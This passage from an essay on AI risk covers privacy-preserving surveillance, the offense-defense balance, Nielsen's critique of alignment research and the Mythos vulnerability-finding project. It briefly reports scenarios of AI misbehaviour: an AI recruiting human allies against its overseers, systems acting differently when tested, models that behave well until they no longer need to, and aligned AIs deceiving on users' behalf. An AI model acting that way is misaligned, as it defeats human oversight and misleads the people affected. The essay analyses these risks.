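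### Surveillance that reveals less

Other researchers have asked whether surveillance has to reduce privacy so much. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel (2018) compared two ways to check a bag for a bomb. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it. A bomb-sniffing dog that never makes mistakes reveals only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear whether it barked.

Software can sometimes do the same with data. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all of them. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of people's records from nearby cell towers and look for a match. With secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method for analyzing data without anyone having to hand it over in readable form, they can learn the names that appear in all three sets of records and no others. Garfinkel believed that Estonia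 had used a related method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

These methods work best when the police know what they are looking for. A dog can learn the smell of explosives, but nobody can train a detector for a weapon that hasn't been thought of yet. Bostrom's system would have to flag suspicious behavior in general, which would mean more false alarms and more innocent people under human review.

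The authorities could also change what the system looks for. A detector built to reveal only bombs could be altered to reveal only dissidents, while still protecting everyone else's privacy. Garfinkel pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, which can let an agency prove that it is following publicly approved rules without revealing their details. Bostrom suggested a system that operates only when several independent parties give permission. These ideas make abuse harder to hide or to carry out alone, but they work only if someone can force the agency to keep providing the proofs or asking for permission. Christiano's critics raised the same problem about removing the singleton-lite.

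Nielsen made the most ambitious proposal, which he called "provably beneficial surveillance." It would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people liberties at least as good as today's, through mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He was extremely hesitant about Bostrom's panopticon and suspected there were other ways out. But he noted that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. He wanted to know why, and whether designers could build on the reasons. He had no design yet and thought developing one would take extensive work.

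The same methods could help with monitoring. Garfinkel observed that governments may refuse arms inspections because inspectors often learn more than they need to, such as the details of a weapons system or a company's trade secrets. Governments would have less reason to refuse an inspection that revealed only whether a laboratory or data center was keeping to the agreement.

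## Does aligned AI help protection more than destruction?

AI could help people contain a destructive technology by making inspections less intrusive, making monitoring cheaper, and finding weaknesses in power grids or software before an attacker does. But the same AI could also help the attacker. Christiano's conclusion depends on which effect is larger, because q, the chance of coordinating in time after AI arrives, doesn't rise if AI speeds up coordination and destruction equally. Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for how the cost of causing harm with a technology compares with the cost of preventing it.

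### What AI offers an attacker

Governments can restrict access to plutonium, but not to technical expertise that anyone can rent or copy. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programs. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted, partly because its members understood the weapons poorly. Nielsen worried that AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence." People who want to end the world tend to lack the skills to do it, and such an increase would make that less of an obstacle.

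Keeping the most capable models away from such people works only for a while. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, so many smaller groups will later be able to build models with abilities that only a few rich companies can produce today. Governments similarly once controlled strong cryptography for strategic reasons, but lost control as computing became cheap.

AI companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen expected these refusals to fail once many groups could build capable AI, because militaries and some open-source developers will want models that answer everything. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to start a pandemic. Nielsen also thought unrestricted systems would always be easier to build than aligned ones. His reason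 was that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal for a developer, while deciding what an AI should refuse requires agreement among people whose views keep changing.

### Does alignment research make things worse?

Nielsen concluded that the danger comes from the power superintelligent AI would give to whoever uses it, and that it makes little difference whether the AI itself stays under control. Scientific understanding can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that greatly speeds up science could take only a few years to uncover a cheap means of mass destruction that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found.

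Nielsen went further and argued that much alignment research increases the danger. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano himself began developing in the mid-2010s. The method trains a model toward the answers that people prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, which helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen called alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it to sell their products. Nobody has the same commercial reason to pay for stronger institutions or for defenses against new weapons.

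He thought it almost never made sense for one more researcher to work on alignment, but he didn't say that people should build superintelligence without aligning it. He compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer needs strong arms but will swim worse after training nothing else. In terms of Christiano's model, someone who joins a well-funded field barely raises the chance that researchers solve alignment in time.

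That is plausible for the kind of alignment that makes a chatbot pleasant to use, but less so for superintelligence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Two months later, in his interview with Patel, he put the odds that any single current approach would let people control superintelligence at no better than even. If he is right, companies are investing too little in the alignment that survival depends on, even though they invest in the kind that sells products.

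In response to Nielsen's essay, one reader suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before they knew of fission, and biologists have warned against mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has yet made. A superintelligence could presumably foresee such dangers too. But the principle would restrain only the AIs aligned to it, and Nielsen's point was that other AIs would not be.

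Another reader thought that defensive technologies only gain time, while an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. Someone else answered that the AI would have to push aside existing governments, which would resist. This commenter expected that in practice the AI would serve one state or one company. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if a superintelligent singleton is coming anyway, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment was still only part of the goal, and the part other people were most likely to supply.

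### Can defenders stay ahead?

A computer scientist at Harvard who rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has argued that hostile AI is survivable as long as the defenders have much more AI on their side, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, might rule the world if it moved back 200 years in time with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated because its rivals are far stronger. Aligned AIs with most of the world's computing power would probably discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

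One commenter doubted that aligned AIs would have most of the power, because developers who are careful about alignment will move more slowly than those who aren't. Christiano expected the opposite, since an AI that doesn't do what its users want isn't very useful to them. His reply doesn't cover an AI that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

Another critic pointed out that the defenders have to succeed against every dangerous technology. Suppose AI leads to 20 of them in quick succession, and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 36 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 82 percent. The critic also thought some defenses might be possible in principle but out of reach when they were needed, just as no one could have deflected an asteroid in 1825.

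The outcomes wouldn't be fully independent, because some measures protect against many dangers at once. Laboratory inspections, for example, could detect several kinds of weapon. This is a reason to aim for Christiano's standard of a house in order rather than rely on a separate defense against each weapon.

Fire gives some idea of what permanent defense costs. Anyone can start a fire for free. Nielsen cited an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and lost another $55 billion to it, together about 1.9 percent of GDP. A rich society can afford to spend five times as much on protection as it loses to fire. But people developed these defenses over thousands of years, and the damage from each fire was limited to a building or a town while they learned.

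Nielsen preferred work that strengthens institutions and defenses outside the AI companies. One version is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a term introduced by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, especially ones that don't depend on a central authority. Better air filters in public buildings, for example, would make many airborne attacks less harmful, whoever launched them, without giving anyone power over others. Christiano's singleton-lite would instead leave the world as fragile as before and keep dangerous technology away from everyone but one agency.

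The weakness of d/acc is that it leaves gaps. An air filter does nothing against a bomb, and a single gap is enough for catastrophe if the weapon is destructive enough. Nielsen admitted that he did not see "a full through line" to success. He also struggled with the fact that developing these defenses will require more and more AI, which strengthens the companies that supply it.

### A trial in software

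In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave defenders a head start. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use the model to repair their own systems first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called this a "differential access program." The project soon had about 50 partners, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The project was defensive, as Buterin's supporters would want, but also centralized, since one company decided who could take part.

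Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had used its Mythos model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the model had improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps.

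*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

A June review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports both sides. It separated finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. An attacker has to do both. To measure exploitation, the reviewers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, but they had used an early version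 of Mythos or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations, and the number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with any good tool. In curl, a data-transfer library that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos had a clearer advantage in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were severe.

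The attack skill of Anthropic's model also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Anthropic could not easily have removed this dangerous skill without making the model less useful to them.

Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted Anthropic's public count for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

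| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every repair and because some 3,200 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms. But a repair protects only the people who install it.

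Most of the delay came from a shortage of people rather than of technical skill. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Businesses had staff ready to repair their own code and did far better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on general sale.

The head start was also short. Mythos led GPT-5.5 by about four months of ordinary progress, and Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

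### Why weapons are different

Software is easier to protect than bodies, crops and cities because once someone has written a fix, everyone can copy it for almost nothing, and the attack it blocks stops working. With a new disease, researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to billions of people. Defenders can also safely attack their own software to find weaknesses, but they can't release a plague to test hospitals. And society can survive many successful cyberattacks and learn from them, while Christiano's problem concerns a technology that people have to stop every time.

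In one respect, software attacks are harder to prevent than attacks with physical weapons. An attacker can copy an exploit for free and use it from anywhere, whereas most physical weapons require materials, equipment and practice, which give the authorities something to control. The Mythos figures could therefore overstate or understate how well AI would protect against other weapons. Slow repairs are the problem most likely to recur with those weapons, because AI can speed up research much more easily than it can speed up the people who have to act on the results.

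### Can coordination keep up?

Coordination also depends on people. AI could draft a treaty in minutes and check the evidence from inspections, but governments would still have to trust the results and legislatures to vote. If the rates of destruction and coordination were equal before AI, and AI then made destruction ten times faster but coordination only twice as fast, q would fall from 1/2 to 1/6.

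Christiano now thinks AI progress could be extremely fast. In September he wrote that algorithms could improve more in the six months after AI fully automates AI research than they had in the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could be several months or several years away. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

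These estimates concern AI itself, not the dangerous technology that comes after it. In the 2016 argument, alignment gets humanity past AI, and AI then makes coordination easier. The September statement changes that order. Christiano now believes that reducing the risk from AI to an acceptable level would itself require domestic and international coordination, which people would have to achieve before they had a trustworthy superintelligence to help them. He thinks AI companies could prepare for this on their own by sharing evidence about risks, working toward common safety standards and slowing down where necessary.

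AI could also make coordination harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported on lectures Christiano gave in Toronto that November. He warned that an AI working against human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or the technology companies were causing the trouble. He added that AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior. This is a problem for any agreement that limits what AI may do, because inspectors can count chips but can't be sure a model will behave the same way after they leave.

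Solving alignment would remove these dangers, but an aligned AI might still deceive people on behalf of its users. Two rival governments with perfectly aligned AIs could each use them to hide a weapons program or divide the other's allies. Nielsen expected such conflicts unless one organization came to dominate all the others, and he thought the world had almost none of the institutions needed to manage them.

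In the Mythos case, a company made the main decisions. AISI tested the model, and IAPS urged policymakers to treat its abilities as a national security risk that needed urgent action.

Nielsen thought it foolish to assume that governance would improve fast enough, although he considered a hopeful precedent. If someone in 5000 BCE had heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would probably have expected ruin. Instead people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. But those institutions took thousands of years to develop, and Christiano estimates that AI may leave only months or years to develop new ones.
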